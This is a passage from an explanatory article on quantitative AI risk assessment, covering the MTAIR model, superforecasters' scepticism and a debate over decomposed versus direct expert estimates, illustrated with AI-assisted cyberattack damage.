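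The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and the MTAIR map consists largely of such arguments. A sceptical user might accept every arrow and still give the outcome little weight. But a map could help fill a gap in the study. The researchers did not know how strongly the answers to different cruxes were correlated, so they could not tell how people would react to several answers at once. An influence diagram represents these connections, but it needs numbers to show how strong they are.

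Commenters disagreed about how much to infer from the result. One participant pointed out that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they gave low estimates, so their resistance is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Another replied that superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament, who had not been selected for scepticism, had not changed their estimates much either. The estimates also date from early 2023, and both groups may have changed their minds since.

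Disagreement about the level of risk does not always prevent a decision. The same commenter argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could justify spending a small share of the world's output to prevent it. The sceptics' estimate of the risk might be high enough to justify a cheap policy with a known effect. A funder would then need MTAIR to estimate that effect, which is impossible using a map without numbers.

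### Many narrow questions or one direct question

MTAIR would have asked experts about many separate quantities and calculated the risk from their answers. In 2026, commenters on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post that proposes numerical risk models for AI, discussed whether this works better than asking for the risk directly. The post argues that developers can reinterpret qualitative safety thresholds when these become inconvenient, and that nobody can tell whether safeguards are sufficient without measuring the harm they are supposed to reduce.

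The dispute was about cyberattacks. The modellers had asked experts how likely a given type of attacker would be to use a given technique against a given target, with help from an AI system of a given ability. They combined the answers into an estimate of total harm. A critic expected better results from describing the AI system in full and asking security experts to estimate the annual damage.

The modellers replied that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. To support breaking questions up, they cited a textbook that draws on three studies from 1988 to 1996, but they conceded that this evidence was old and might not apply. They were also unsure whether the gain in accuracy would remain after the answers were combined.

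The critic saw the easier agreement as a warning sign. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects them, and the calculation hides that disagreement. Suppose two experts both accept 1,000 attempted attacks a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per success. The model gives a total of $100 million, but neither expert believes it. One thinks that profitable attacks will attract imitators and triple the number of attempts, raising the damage to $300 million. The other thinks that companies will improve their defences and halve the success rate, reducing the damage to $50 million.

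The modellers acknowledged that their model was static and treated its inputs as independent. Including dependencies between the inputs would require asking experts for more estimates, which might be unreliable. They thought asking experts directly for an overall estimate also had a hidden weakness, because the experts might be imagining quite different scenarios. They hoped to use both methods and check one against the other, but lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

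MTAIR's plan to examine concepts and structure first partly addressed the critic's objection, because experts could have challenged the connections before supplying the numbers. Narrow questions also have an advantage that matters more for comparing policies than for forecasting. A researcher could ask experts for the risk of catastrophe with and without a research grant, but in the earlier worked example those figures were 30.2 and 31.0 per cent, and most people would probably give the same round number for both. An expert is more likely to be able to judge how much sooner the research would finish with a larger budget, which the grant affects directly. The modellers similarly argued that their method shows how much each factor contributes to the risk, and therefore where a safeguard would help most.

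However, their case was for cyberattacks, where incidents and tests can supply some evidence. They agreed that loss of control over AI, the subject of the MTAIR map, was a very different problem, and said they were taking a more qualitative approach to it.
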